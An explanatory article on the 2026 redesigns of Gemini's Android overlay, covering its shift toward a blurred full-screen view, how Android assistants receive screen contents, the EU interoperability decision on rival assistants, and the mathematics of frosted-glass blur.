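# Gemini's full-screen frosted glass interface on Android

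## Gemini on Android before August 2026

In August 2026, Google began replacing the Gemini assistant's floating card on Android phones with a full-screen view that makes whatever is behind it look like frosted glass. Android Central reported the change at the start of the month.

Gemini is the name of both Google's AI models and the assistant that runs on them. The assistant started as a chatbot called Bard. Google renamed it on 8 February 2024 and announced an Android app for it the same day, according to Google's *Release Notes* (2026). The app had more than 900 million monthly users by May 2026, according to *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026), which Google published for I/O, its annual developer conference.

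### The app, the overlay and Gemini Live

The full Gemini app opens from an icon and fills the screen, with past chats and settings in a side menu. The overlay is a smaller interface that opens on top of whatever the phone is showing, such as the home screen or a half-written email. It appears instead of the full app when someone calls Gemini by voice or gesture, according to Google's *Get started with the Gemini mobile app*, and it can take the contents of the screen into account. Over a YouTube video, for instance, it may offer to answer questions about the video. For most of its history, the overlay was a floating card, meaning a bar or panel that covered only part of the screen.

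Gemini Live is a mode for spoken conversation, and people can start it from either place. Hsiao (2024), in *Gemini makes your mobile device a powerful AI assistant*, introduced it as a way to have a free-flowing conversation with Gemini in which the user can interrupt an answer, pause and come back later, or keep talking with the phone locked. At first only paying subscribers had it. The overlay also accepts speech, but its microphone button transcribes one request at a time, while Live keeps the conversation open.

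Users usually open the overlay by holding down the power button, saying "Hey Google", or swiping up from a bottom corner of the screen. Which gesture works depends on the phone. *Android is reimagining your phone with Gemini* (Samat, 2024) lists the corner swipe for Samsung phones and the power button for Google's Pixels. "Hey Google" works only after the user has turned it on.

The overlay is part of the Google app, which also handles Search, rather than the Gemini app or Android itself. Google says this app "hosts the digital assistant capabilities" of both Gemini and the older Google Assistant. Android's settings list the default assistant as "Google" whichever of the two a person uses, and Google warns on its help pages that deleting the Gemini app does not by itself remove Gemini as the phone's assistant. Google can therefore redesign the overlay on both Samsung phones and Pixels by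 updating the Google app through the Play Store, without a new version of Android.

Even phone journalists have been unsure which app controls Gemini. Droid Life's *Gemini's Fancy New UI Starts Rolling Out to Wider Audience*, from January 2025, suggested updating the Gemini app or the Google app, "whichever truly controls Gemini". Updating doesn't always help, because Google tends to release a redesign to some users before others, in a staged rollout. Two people with the same model of phone can see different overlays for weeks. The dates that follow are when reporters saw a design arrive, and many users got it later.

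### From glowing panel to pill

Gemini's full-screen interface on Android predates its floating one. In the first months after the February 2024 launch, users gave their first command in a small panel, and everything after that opened full screen, the news site 9to5Google (2024) explained that May. Google had just announced at I/O that answers would soon stay in the panel too.

That panel reached phones in August 2024. It had a soft glow around its edge and showed answers while the app underneath stayed open, according to Android Authority's *Asking for Gemini's help on Android is getting a lot prettier* (2024). Google said this would help people stay on task. Users who preferred the old full-screen view could tap an icon in the top right corner to expand the panel. The change was for all users, not only the subscribers who had Live, according to TechRadar's *Google's Gemini AI gets a literal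 glow up in the latest update*.

The Gemini overlay was a fairly large panel. Droid Life described a dark box with a "Good morning" greeting, a control to expand the window and several buttons. Nobody seems to have measured it, but Android Authority's *Google is working on a new look for the Gemini overlay* (2024) described its text box as taking up "a chunk of the screen", and that was before Gemini had answered anything.

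The same article, from November 2024, showed a slimmer version that Android Authority had found through a teardown, which means inspecting an app's code and switching on unreleased features. Some users had this version by early December, and Google released it widely in January 2025 with version 16.2.40 of the Google app. 9to5Google's *Google widely rolling out Gemini overlay redesign for Android* described the new design, in which the box had become a bar one row high. The bar held a "plus" menu for the camera and photo gallery, a field with the words "Ask Gemini", a microphone and a shortcut to Live. Google had removed the greeting, the handle for split-screen use and the button that opened the full app.

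When idle, the overlay took up a strip at the bottom of the display. The text field grew taller as the phone transcribed the user's speech, and suggestions such as "Ask about screen" appeared above the bar on the left. The blue and purple glow looked stronger around such a small shape. Droid Life described the glow as pink and blue, likened it to Apple's Siri, and judged the redesign cosmetic, with no new functions. That seems a little harsh, given how much of the screen the redesign freed.

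The next two changes were more cosmetic. In July 2025 Google replaced the blue and purple with its four company colours, red, yellow, green and blue, as 9to5Google's *Google rolls out four-color glow for Gemini overlay on Android* reported. In August it changed the bar's shape and animation. The bar had previously slid up from the bottom edge in one piece, with rounded corners. Now a circle rose from just under the gesture bar, the thin line at the bottom of the screen, and stretched into a pill as wide as the display, according to Li in *Gemini overlay getting a vibrant, bubbly redesign on Android*. The buttons stayed where they were. A drag handle opened the full app, so Google had by then restored the route it removed in January. Li liked the movement but noticed that the pill now looked much like Circle to Search, Google's tool for looking up something on the screen by drawing a ring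 around it.

Few people had the pill at first. Android Authority's *Gemini's 'bouncy' makeover starts rolling out, and it's kinda fun to watch* (13 August 2025) relied on one Reddit user and three Telegram users. The pill took up about as much space as the bar had, one row across the full width.

Li's *Gemini overlay switching to fullscreen glow on Android* reports that, some time later, a single Android user saw that the glow had moved from the text box to the edges of the whole screen, with some of the coloured waves reaching towards the middle. The pill stayed the same size. One phone is weak evidence of what Google intended, but it shows that the company was already testing effects far beyond the text box well before August 2026.

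### The redesigns of 2026

Through 2025, users could do little in the overlay besides type or speak a request. In February 2026, Google added the full app's Tools menu to the right of the "plus" icon, as described in 9to5Google's *Gemini overlay redesign on Android adds full Tools menu* (2026). Users could then request images, videos or music from the menu, or start longer tasks such as Deep Research, which compiles a report from many sources.

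In April, Google merged the pill's two side-by-side menus. 9to5Google reported that the pill became slightly narrower, with larger "Ask Gemini" text and a thin outline for the microphone, and that tapping the "plus" now opened a sheet from the bottom of the screen. The sheet covered much more of the display than the earlier menus. It had large rounded squares along the top for options such as photos, camera and files, with the tools listed underneath.

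The April design also had a new panel for Gemini's answers. Android Authority's *Gemini deep dive reveals some major changes for the overlay* (2026), a teardown of version 17.13.61 of the Google app, showed the panel in a screenshot but did not describe its height. Answers still appeared on the overlay instead of opening the full app. About a week later, the design appeared outside the test versions, on the Pixel 10a of one of the site's writers. Android Authority's *Are you seeing Gemini's UI changes?* reported that nobody else on the team had it yet.

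Gemini Live changed at the same time, in the spring of 2026. Starting it inside the app had opened a separate full-screen view, but now the conversation began on the screen the user was already looking at. A few months later, Google moved another part of Gemini into a full-screen view.

### Neural Expressive

At I/O on 19 May 2026, Google named its new style Neural Expressive. It is a design language, a set of rules for how a company's software looks, moves and responds to touch. Google's announcement defined it by "fluid animations, vibrant colors, new typography and haptic feedback" (small vibrations the user feels when touching the phone). Google released it on the web, Android and iOS that day.

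Google grouped several changes in behaviour under the same heading. Live became part of the ordinary chat, so users could switch between typing and talking. The microphone stopped cutting people off mid-thought. Answers were to use pictures, timelines and narrated videos instead of long blocks of text.

9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Neural Expressive’ redesign, 3.5 Flash, 24/7 Spark agent* (2026) described a redesign of the full app with a pill-shaped box for typing, a colour gradient behind a central greeting, and a side menu that now filled the screen. Some Android users had received it a day early. Android Authority's *Android users are finally starting to see Google's major Gemini app design* (2026) compared it with the iPhone version, which had a translucent look apparently modelled on Apple's Liquid Glass. The Android app of May 2026 lacked that look, so it was not the origin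 of the frosted glass.

It is less clear whether Neural Expressive covered the overlay at launch. In its written announcement, Google promised a redesign of "the entire Gemini experience" but did not mention a full-screen overlay or any other kind. Božović (2026), in *Gemini dobio novi „blur“ interfejs koji stiže na Android telefone*, a Serbian report on the August change, stated that Google had announced the new look at I/O, which fits the design language but is not confirmed for the full-screen overlay by the written announcement. However, Mohammed, in *New Gemini UI with Colourful Theme and Animations Finally Starts Rolling out*, counted a redesigned overlay as part of the same overhaul, and 9to5Google was referring to a "Neural Expressive overlay" by June.

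The style most likely reached the overlay in pieces. The overlay had the new layout, with the merged menu and thinner icons, in April, before the full app did. In late July, Android Authority's *Gemini's glowy makeover appears headed for the floating overlay and Live screens* (2026) found that Google was still testing the moving colours on the overlay. *Google is giving Gemini's overlay a literal sparkle on your Android phone* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the colours reached Android phones in general only with a Google app update at the end of October. In May the overlay kept its basic form, a solid bar floating near the bottom of the screen with the user's app visible above it.

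### The last floating card

Google made two more changes to the card early in the summer of 2026. Gemini had kept its own white and blue while much of Android took its colours from the user's wallpaper. The first change gave the floating bar a faint tint from the wallpaper and the Live button a darker shade of it, according to Android Authority's *Google's wallpaper-based Gemini redesign is finally rolling out to users*. The full app and the size of the bar stayed the same. The new colours appeared in beta versions of the Google app, which volunteers test before general release, so many people probably never saw them on the old card.

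The second adjustment was to the "plus" menu. It had offered all the tools in April, but the version in use by June listed only image creation and Personal Intelligence, a setting that lets Gemini draw on the user's Gmail, Photos and other Google services. On 22 June 9to5Google's *Gemini overlay gets expanded ‘plus’ menu to do more without opening app* (2026) reported that Google had added video, music, Canvas (a workspace for drafting documents and code) and Guided learning. Deep Research now required the full app, because it needs a larger box for its sources and files. The longer list pushed the row of attachment buttons further up the screen, which 9to5Google said made the menu slightly harder to use with one hand.

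In that version, holding down the power button while reading a web page opened a rounded bar at the bottom of the screen, slightly narrower than the display. The bar had a "plus" on the left, "Ask Gemini" in fairly large letters, an outlined microphone and the Live button. The page stayed visible above it. Tapping the "plus" opened the sheet, with buttons for the current screen, photos, camera, files, Google Drive and notebooks along the top and the six tools below. When the user typed a question into the bar, the answer appeared in a panel on the overlay, still on top of the page. Tapping anywhere outside the overlay dismissed it. Sharma and AssembleDebug (2026) reported on 18 June, in *Google's Gemini overlay bubble is getting a fresh gradient design*, that Google was testing a way to shrink it into a small bubble instead.

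## The August 2026 redesign and its rollout

On 1 August 2026, Android Central reported that Google was replacing Gemini's floating card with a full-screen frosted glass view. Three days later, the Serbian technology site Benchmark published Božović's *Gemini dobio novi „blur“ interfejs koji stiže na Android telefone*, which named two phones that had the new view. The little public evidence for the August design comes mostly from these two reports.

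### What the new view looks like

In June, holding down the power button while reading an email opened a bar near the bottom of the screen, and the email stayed readable above it. In the August design, Gemini fills the whole display and blurs the email behind it. A strong blur leaves large shapes and colours visible but makes words unreadable. The icons and wallpaper are also blurred when someone opens Gemini from the home screen. Božović called the frosted glass effect pronounced and wrote that it visually separates the assistant from the open app or home screen.

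The text box probably stays near the bottom of the screen, where Google has kept it since at least January 2025 and where it remained in October 2026. If so, users would type or speak their requests there, as before.

Where the answer appears is harder to guess. On the old card, answers appeared in a separate panel on top of the app. A full-screen view has room for Gemini to put the answer directly on the blurred background, which would be a good reason to blur it, since text over a sharp web page is hard to read. But Google could also have kept the panel and blurred everything around it.

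The August view is still the Gemini overlay, even though it takes up as much of the screen as the full Gemini app. When a user opens it over an email, for example, they can still tell that the email is there behind the frosted glass, whereas the full app hides it completely.

### Who saw it

A Reddit user noticed the design first, according to Božović, and others then confirmed it on phones such as Samsung's Galaxy S26 Ultra and Google's Pixel 10 Pro XL. Božović added that the release had only begun to reach some users.

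Two phones are a small sample, but they come from different manufacturers. If the blur had appeared on only one brand, it could have come from Samsung's own software or a Pixel update. Because it appeared on both, it more likely came from the Google app, which contains the overlay on both phones.

The number of independent sightings is unclear. The Reddit post and the confirmations come second-hand, through Benchmark, and Android Central may have started from the same post, so the two articles may not be separate observations. They agree on the main point, that a full-screen design was replacing a floating one.

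Božović wrote that Google had announced the new look at I/O in May, but Google's written notices from around the time of the release don't mention it. On 31 July, the day before Android Central's report, Google published its monthly list of new features, *Find out what's new in the Gemini app in July's Gemini Drop* (2026). The list included dictation on Macs, two new Flash models, images with the user's own avatar and connections to services such as Dropbox, but not the overlay. As of 8 August, the release notes had no entry for a blurred or full-screen overlay either. In its I/O notes, Google mentioned Neural Expressive only to explain why answers in the "main chat" would contain more pictures and video.

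The redesign's absence from Google's release notes is only weak evidence that it hasn't reached users. The notes also omit the Tools menu added to the overlay in February 2026 and the new layout from April, and both of those reached users. Google seems to use the notes for models, features and subscriptions, and to leave out changes to the overlay's look.

### Why two phones with the same app can differ

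Google has two ways of controlling who gets a redesign. The first is the app update. The Play Store lets a developer send a new version to a small percentage of users and raise that percentage over the following days, so that a serious bug affects only a few people.

The second is a switch inside the app. Programmers put both the old and new designs into the same version and leave the new one off. The app regularly fetches settings from Google's servers, and these can differ by account, phone model or country, or at random. Two people with the same phone and the same version of the Google app can therefore see different overlays. Google can also turn a design off the same way, without an update, so a user may have a new overlay one week and lose it the next.

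Google has released changes to the overlay gradually for years. *Google is testing a smaller, more reachable Gemini overlay on tablets* (Android Authority, 2025) describes an overlay that shrank from about two thirds of a tablet's width to one third, in what seemed to be a slow release from Google's servers. The slim bar of January 2025 and the layout of April 2026 also spread gradually. Android users don't always get changes first. In May 2026, a pattern of flowing dots appeared in Gemini's glow on iPhones a few days before anyone saw it on Android (Android Authority, 2026).

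The switch also explains why journalists often tell readers who can't find a new design to force-stop the Google app, which means shutting it down completely from Android's settings. When the app restarts, it can apply settings that hadn't yet taken effect. If Google hasn't turned the design on for that account or phone, force-stopping won't make it appear.

From the outside, the start of a staged rollout looks like an experiment. Google intends a staged rollout to reach everyone eventually, whereas in an experiment it shows a design to a sample of users, compares their behaviour with everyone else's, and may then drop the design. Google sometimes says when it is experimenting, as in November 2025, when it wrote in its release notes that two experimental layouts for answers were going to "different subsets of users". It gave no such explanation in August 2026, and the sightings on a few phones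 fit either possibility equally well.

### The July teardown

Eight days before Android Central's report, Android Authority found a different redesign of the overlay in a teardown of version 17.43.11 of the Google app. The testers had enabled the design themselves.

A teardown is good evidence of what Google is building but much weaker evidence of what users will get. Google can change or abandon a design before release, as Android Authority noted in its usual warning. A sighting on an ordinary phone, even from a single Reddit user, is stronger evidence of what users will get because it means Google has switched the design on for somebody.

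The overlay in the July teardown was still a floating bar, slightly slimmer than the one then in use. Its edges blurred a little while the user was talking to Gemini, and coloured dots floated around them. Some of the colour also showed around the edge of Gemini's floating answer window. The opening animation seemed deliberately slow. Android Authority called the effect "gauzy" and noted that the bar seemed to glow but wasn't truly transparent.

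A new "Talk Live" button in the overlay moved the conversation to Gemini Live. Live had a similar redesign, with a smaller central button whose misty outline kept changing shape.

The August design blurred the app behind Gemini, whereas the July design had blurred the edges of Gemini's own bar and left the app unchanged.

### From the Pixel 11 to other phones

Google announced the Pixel 11 series on 12 August. *The Pixel 11 series is getting its own taste of Gemini Intelligence* (Sood, 2026) covered the AI features Google presented at the event, such as one that turns rambling speech into polished text. The overlay from the July teardown also arrived on these phones, according to Gangwar, and owners of other phones waited about eleven weeks for it.

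On 29 October, 9to5Google noticed that the new overlay had arrived on every device it tested, according to TecStudio's *Gemini libera novo design com blur para todos os Android* (2026), a Brazilian report. Gangwar photographed it on a Vivo X300 Ultra the next day. Omura confirmed it on a Pixel 10 Pro in HelenTech's *Android 版 Gemini のオーバーレイ、新デザインが Pixel 11 以外のデバイスでも表示。ぼかしと色の粒を強化*. This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for the August view because several named reporters saw the overlay on their own phones.

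The October overlay opens with a sparkling animation and tiny dots around the "Ask Gemini" box. A heavy blur over the bar almost erases the outline of the pill. When the animation ends, the outer edge of the bar is see-through, unlike the old pill, which was one solid colour. Light shading along the edges of the text box gives it some depth. TecStudio reported that specks and swirls of colour keep moving after the animation ends.

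Reporters differed on how much had changed. TecStudio, working from 9to5Google's screenshots, described a solid shape dissolving into a translucent one. Gangwar found the shading fairly clear in dark mode but thought that in light mode the box looked "pretty much the same as it always has", and HelenTech agreed about light mode. Some of the disagreement may be because they were describing different moments, since the blur and dots are most obvious while the overlay is opening.

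Gangwar attributed the release to an update of the Google app. But the July version already contained some form of the design, so part of the October release may have been Google turning it on for more phones. That would also explain why TecStudio and Gangwar both recommended force-stopping the app if the design didn't appear.

A week later, Google was testing a variation on the overlay's opening animation. *Google is quietly reworking Gemini’s sidebar and testing a new overlay animation* (Rao, 2026) describes a teardown of version 17.73.15 of the Google app. In the released version, opening the overlay produced a prominent pattern of dots across the bottom of the screen. The test version had a longer animation that began with the same dots and ended in a glow along the bottom edges. Rao could not say whether or when Google would release it.

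| Date in 2026 | Design | Where it appeared | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July | Floating bar with blurred edges and coloured dots | Teardown of Google app 17.43.11 | Android Authority |
| 1 August | Full-screen view in frosted glass | Android phones | Android Central |
| 4 August | Full-screen view in frosted glass | Galaxy S26 Ultra and Pixel 10 Pro XL, some users only | Božović |
| From August | Floating bar from the July teardown | Pixel 11 series | Gangwar |
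| 29–30 October | Floating bar from the July teardown | Other Android phones | TecStudio, Gangwar, HelenTech |
| 6 November | Longer opening animation for the floating bar | Teardown of Google app 17.73.15 | Rao |

### One redesign or two?

The August view and the October bar may be different designs, although their dates are close and their styles are similar. Božović connected the August view with the look Google had presented at I/O, and the October bar belongs to that style. These similarities could suggest that the August reports described the same blurry bar and exaggerated its size.

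The descriptions don't match, however. Božović wrote that a full-screen design was replacing the floating field, which is hard to read as a description of a slimmer floating bar. The phones don't match well either. The bar came to the Pixel 11 first and reached other models at the end of October, while the August sightings were on a Galaxy S26 Ultra and a Pixel 10 Pro XL, before Google had announced the Pixel 11. Google could have given the bar to a few older phones early, but that wouldn't explain why the reports described a full-screen design.

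These were probably two designs, and the full-screen one does not seem to have become standard by the end of October. The "old" overlay in the 9to5Google screenshots that TecStudio reproduced was the pill, with a crisp outline and no blur. Omura's Pixel 10 Pro is a smaller version of one of the August phones, and the change Omura noticed on it was the new bar. Gangwar (2026), in *Gemini could finally let you use your phone while it thinks*, still called Gemini "a floating overlay" on 1 September, a month after the first report of the overlay's replacement.

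Some evidence on the other side comes from McNeal (2026), who complained in *Google's new Gemini feature aimed at multitaskers is starting to roll out* on 4 September about the overlay "taking over the screen". The phrase fits the August view, but it could also describe the earlier, smaller card, since the user might have to close that too before doing anything else. McNeal was introducing a minimize button that Android Authority had first found signs of in 2025, when the overlay was still a card.

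Ubergizmo's December report, *Google Gemini Tests New Floating Conversation Mode On Android* (2026), is harder to dismiss. It calls the existing overlay "expansive" and describes the floating mode as something new that Google is testing. That test would be odd if conversations with Gemini already floated in a small window. The overlay may open as a bar and grow once the conversation starts. The August and October reports could then both be accurate, with one describing the overlay during a conversation and the other describing it as it opens.

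It seems more likely that Google ran a limited test and did not extend it, since so many phones still had the plain pill in October, but the question is open. A screen recording from one of the August phones, from the press of the power button to the end of an answer, would probably settle it.

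## How the assistant opens over an app and reads the screen

Android lets people choose one app as their phone's digital assistant. That app can open a window over whatever they are doing and receive a copy of what was on the screen when they called it. On phones with Gemini, the Google app is that assistant app. The August redesign changed how the window looks, but blurring the background doesn't by itself limit what the app receives.

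### The role, the service and the session

The assistant gets its privileges by holding a role. Android Developers' *RoleManager*, part of Google's documentation for programmers, defines a role as a unique name with certain privileges attached. Several apps can qualify for a role without holding it. The app that holds the assistant role can also read the call log and text messages, according to Android Developers.

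An app can qualify as an assistant in two ways. The easier way is to declare in its manifest, the file that tells Android what an app can do, that it responds to Android's general request for assistance. Android then opens one of the app's ordinary screens when the user calls up the assistant. An article on the programming site DEV Community shows an app called viewfAInder making this declaration in a few lines.

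The other way, which takes more work, is to build a voice interaction service. Android keeps this service running all the time so that it can listen for a phrase like "Hey Google". For that reason, Android Developers' *VoiceInteractionService* advises keeping it small and putting the interface in a separate process that does its work only when someone calls the assistant. The service must also require a special permission from anything that connects to it, so that other apps can't abuse it.

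When the user holds the power button, Android starts a session, which is one round of interaction between the user and the assistant. The session has its own window, and the assistant's developer decides what to draw in it. When the user presses Home or Back, the session normally hides its window instead of shutting down. Android can destroy the hidden session later if it needs the memory.

By default, the app underneath doesn't adjust its layout for the assistant's window, and the window catches every touch inside its frame, according to Android Developers' *VoiceInteractionSession*. The frame can be much bigger than the visible part because a developer can leave most of it transparent. Tapping anywhere outside the old floating card dismissed it, so its window may already have covered the whole display. If so, the August redesign filled in the transparent part of an existing window.

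Google could also have built the overlay as an "assistant activity", a full app screen that Android puts in a separate layer above other apps, even in split-screen mode. A user would have trouble telling the two designs apart.

Android can draw its own effect when someone holds down the power button, if the assistant has turned that effect on. Some of the movement on the display when the assistant opens may therefore come from the phone's system software rather than the Google app, which makes screenshots and videos of new Gemini animations slightly harder to interpret.

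### How this differs from drawing over other apps

Ordinary apps can also put windows over other apps. Messaging apps use this for floating chat bubbles, and screen dimmers use it to cover the screen with a dark, see-through layer. The user first has to allow this in a setting usually called "Display over other apps".

The "Display over other apps" permission lets an app draw its window but not read what is underneath. A chat bubble floating over a bank statement, for example, gets neither the statement's text nor a picture of it. To see the screen, the app would need a different permission, such as the one for screen recording. An assistant with a session doesn't need the "Display over other apps" permission, and Android can give it the contents of the screen when it opens.

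Android Developers asks app makers to remove their floating windows promptly, because the user may open the assistant at any moment and a leftover window could interfere with it.

### What Android can give the assistant

A session can request a structured description of the screen, a screenshot, or both. The description lists the parts of the app's windows and the text in them. For a restaurant's page, it might include a heading with the restaurant's name, a line with its opening hours and a button labelled "Reserve". The description comes largely from the same information that screen readers use for blind people, so an app with good accessibility support is easier for an assistant to read. If an app draws its text in an unusual way, the description will lack that text unless the app supplies it.

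The screenshot is a picture of the display, so it shows photographs, maps and charts that the description may leave out or reduce to a caption. But software has to recognise the words in a screenshot before it can use them, while the description already contains them as text.

Apps can add details that aren't visible. A browser can supply the page's web address, and a music app can identify the album playing. If two apps share the screen, Android can send a separate description for each. A description can fail to arrive, for instance because it was too large.

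Users can switch off the text and the screenshot separately in Android's settings for the default assistant. If the screenshot is off, the session never gets one, even if the assistant requests it. On work phones, an administrator can stop the collection of this data for the work profile.

An app can also block capture by marking a window as secure, as banking apps commonly do. The assistant then receives an empty description, and the screenshot may be missing. Android has no switch for the whole app, so developers have to mark each window, including pop-up dialogs. A developer could protect an account page but forget the dialog that opens on top of it. Marking a window as secure also doesn't stop the app from deliberately giving the assistant information.

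Blocking can apply to just part of the screen, such as a protected video. *SurfaceView reports setSecure in AssistStructure*, a change to Android's code by Lee, added a note to the description so that an assistant can tell which areas of the screenshot will be blank.

### Gemini's "Screen content" tool

Gemini originally read the screen only when the user asked it to. The user opened the overlay, tapped "Ask about screen" and typed a question. In February 2026, Android Authority's *Google is testing a cleaner Gemini overlay* reported that Google was testing a "Screen content" option in the "plus" menu for the same purpose. The article argued that most people would never find actions hidden in a menu, which seems right, especially as the actions change from one app to the next.

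The name of the menu option for sharing the screen has changed. By mid-May, the menu offered "Add this page" for web pages in Chrome and "Screen context" for other content, according to Jetstream's *Android Gemini Adds New “Screen Context” Menu* (2026). Both attached what was on display to the user's question as a file. In June, 9to5Google listed the option as "Screen". It probably survived the summer's redesigns, because the overlay still had its "plus" menu at the end of September, according to Rao and AssembleDebug's *Here’s your first glimpse at Google Gemini's overlay upgrades* (2026).

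*Use screen actions to chat with the Gemini mobile app*, a help page that predates the August design, is Google's clearest account of what leaves the phone. When the user taps one of the suggestions above the text box, Gemini uploads the information on the screen or in the open file, which can mean a screenshot, a PDF or a web address. Most suggestions submit this material immediately. The exception is "Ask about…", which waits for the user to write a question. Users who dislike the immediate submission can hold down a suggestion and turn it off.

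Since December 2025, Gemini has also been able to check the screen without a tap when it infers that a question is about it, such as "what's the image on my screen?" Google calls this Intelligent Screen Context and offers it only in English. In early tests it recognised such questions about half the time, according to Android Authority's *Gemini stops making you manually hit 'Ask about screen'* (2025), though the rate may well have improved in the year since. Gemini's settings have separate switches for text and screenshots, the same division that Android makes.

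Android can give the Google app a description of the screen as soon as the overlay opens, before the user has asked anything. Uploading is a separate step that, according to Google's help page, follows a tap or a question. The overlay needs some information before then, because it shows the option to ask about a PDF only when one is open. The phone could detect the PDF without sending anything to Google, but the help page doesn't explain how Gemini chooses its suggestions.

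### Why blur doesn't stop the assistant reading

A person can't read an email behind the August view, so users might assume that Gemini can't either, or that Google blurred the email to protect it.

Blurring the display can't affect the structured description, because that is text from the app. The screenshot shows what the user was viewing when the session started, before the blur appears. An assistant can also request a new capture while its window is open, and blur might then matter if Android included that window in the picture. But that would interfere with a feature Google is still extending. Mehta and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Gemini’s floating overlay now helps you compare prices*, reported on 25 November that the overlay answers questions in shopping apps by taking a screenshot of the page behind it. This isn't direct evidence about the full-screen view, but Google would have had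 little reason to make that version worse at the same task.

A banking app that blocks capture may also be easy to read above a small floating card while Gemini receives nothing from it. Someone who wants to keep a page from Gemini can check the two switches in the settings and watch what they tap, since the clarity of the background doesn't show what Gemini receives.

### An example: a restaurant page

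Suppose someone has a restaurant's page open in a food delivery app and wants to know which main courses are vegetarian.

When someone looking at a restaurant's page in a delivery app holds down the power button, Android checks which app is set as the assistant, finds the Google app and starts a session. If the user's settings allow it and the delivery app hasn't marked the page as secure, Android can give the assistant a screenshot and a description of the page that includes the restaurant's name, the dishes and the prices. Then the overlay appears.

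The user taps the "plus", chooses "Screen" and types "Which of these mains are vegetarian?" Gemini sends the question and the captured page to Google's servers. The model uses the dish names and its training data about food to generate an answer, which appears in the overlay. With Intelligent Screen Context on, the user could have asked without opening the "plus" menu, but Gemini might not have linked "these" to the dishes on the screen.

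A screenshot captures only what is on the display, so Gemini may miss dishes further down the page and could wrongly conclude that the restaurant has one vegetarian main when it has four. In Chrome, "Add this page" might avoid this problem if it gives Gemini the web address, because Gemini could then look at the whole page. If the menu lists "Grandmother's lasagne" without its ingredients, Gemini has to guess whether it's vegetarian.

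Google's developer guide also uses a restaurant example, written for an older feature called Now on Tap. The assistant offered a link that opened the restaurant in another app, and the user took over from there. Google now wants Gemini to do more. *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence* (Brooks, 2026) describes holding the power button with a grocery list on the screen and asking Gemini to fill a shopping cart from it, after which the user gives the final confirmation.

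### Can rival assistants do the same?

Any developer can build a voice interaction service, and if the user selects that app as the assistant, Android gives it a session, a window, a description of the screen and a screenshot. The power button opens whichever assistant the user has selected. Phone makers can influence the choice a little, since Google lets them label certain assistants as "optimized" in the settings, according to Android Authority's *Android may soon recommend you use an 'optimized' voice assistant* (2025).

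The European Commission, which enforces the EU's Digital Markets Act, found that key Android features were "almost exclusively available to Gemini". Its examples included starting an assistant by voice, understanding the user's context and taking actions in other apps. Any selected assistant can request a screenshot after a button press, but the Commission's measures go further, covering live access to the screen and suggestions that appear before the user calls the assistant.

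The European Commission opened proceedings on 27 January 2026 and adopted a binding decision on 16 July (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). Google must give competing AI services free access to 11 Android features, and this access must be as effective as Google's own. The features include the long press on the home button or navigation handle, wake words, screen contents and the ability to operate other apps in the background. Google can't limit this access to the phone's default assistant (European Commission, *Alphabet specification proceedings*). A person could therefore keep Gemini on the power button and open a competitor with a wake word.

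Most of this must arrive with Android 18, by 1 August 2027. Support for responding to several assistants' wake words at once must arrive with Android 19, by 1 August 2028.

Google may limit five of the features to services that it or independent bodies have certified as meeting privacy and security standards. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, criticised this part of the decision because it lets Google help decide which competitors qualify, and because the five are nearly the same as the features a rival needs most. They include operating other apps and making suggestions based on what is on the screen. They don't include live access to the screen, so a rival could view the screen live without a certificate but would need one to offer suggestions based on it.

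Google's main objection is security. In July it warned that giving outside apps such deep permissions would bypass the phone's safeguards (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). The concern has some merit, because an assistant that can read the screen and press buttons in other apps would be very useful to a criminal who controlled it. Certification is the Commission's answer to that risk, so it is hard to see how Google could cite the risk and also object to certification.

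In September Google appealed to the EU's General Court against the decision and a separate order to share search data, as Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reported. Under EU law, a decision stays in force during an appeal unless the court suspends it, so the 2027 deadline applies for now.

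## How a frosted glass background is drawn

Designers make frosted glass on a screen by combining transparency, blur and tint. A transparent overlay shows the app behind it, but with transparency alone, Gemini's text could appear over the sharp text of an email. Blur spreads each point of the email over its surroundings, so the words disappear while larger patches of colour remain. Tint is a partly opaque layer of colour on top that shifts the colours behind it towards its own without softening edges.

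The strength of a tint depends on its opacity, which programmers call alpha and write here as a number from 0 to 1:

colour on screen = alpha × tint + (1 − alpha) × background

If a mid-grey tint has a brightness of 170, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and an alpha of two thirds, a white point behind it appears at about 198 and a black point at about 113. The tint reduces the difference between them by two thirds, from 255 to 85. This reduction is the same for a tiny letter as for a large photograph, whereas blur reduces contrast more in small details than in large ones.

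### Blur as a weighted average

The simplest way to blur a picture is to replace each pixel with the average of the pixels around it. *Video Game Blurs (and how the best one works)* (FrostKiwi, 2025) starts with this method, known as a box blur. Averaging over a 7 by 7 square means reading 49 pixels for each pixel of the result, and a stronger blur needs a bigger square, which means many more readings.

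In a box blur, a pixel at the corner of the square counts as much as the one next to the centre, which tends to leave blocky marks around bright spots. A Gaussian blur gives nearby pixels more weight. For a pixel x columns and y rows away from the centre, the weight is:

G(x, y) = 1/(2πσ²) × exp(−(x² + y²)/(2σ²))

The spread, σ, is the standard deviation of the bell curve, measured in pixels. With a spread of 10, a pixel 10 away counts about 61% as much as the one in the centre, a pixel 20 away about 14%, and a pixel 30 away about 1%. The weights add up to 1, so the blur doesn't make the picture brighter or darker overall.

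Stripes show what this does to detail. Suppose the background is a smooth pattern of light and dark stripes that repeats every P pixels. After a Gaussian blur the pattern is still there, but it keeps only this fraction of its contrast:

exp(−2π²σ²/P²)

With a spread of 10 pixels and stripes that repeat every 20 pixels, the fraction of contrast that remains is exp(−4.93), or about 0.7%, because each average takes in several light and dark stripes that nearly cancel out. With stripes that repeat every 200 pixels, the fraction is exp(−0.049), or about 95%, because most of the pixels in each average come from the same stripe.

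The strokes of small letters on a modern phone are very roughly 10 to 20 pixels apart, so this blur erases them. A dark photo several hundred pixels wide on a white page stays visible, with soft edges. Lines of text 60 pixels apart keep about 58% of their contrast, so a reader would see grey bands in place of the sentences.

These numbers only illustrate the arithmetic. They aren't Google's settings for Gemini, which nobody seems to have published.

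### Android's window blur

In Android 12, Google gave app developers a way to blur other apps. *Window blurs*, a page in the Android Open Source Project's documentation, describes two versions, which developers can combine. "Background blur" applies only within the edges of the app's window, so a small dialog looks like a pane of frosted glass on an otherwise sharp screen. "Blur behind" applies to the whole screen behind the window, whatever the window's size.

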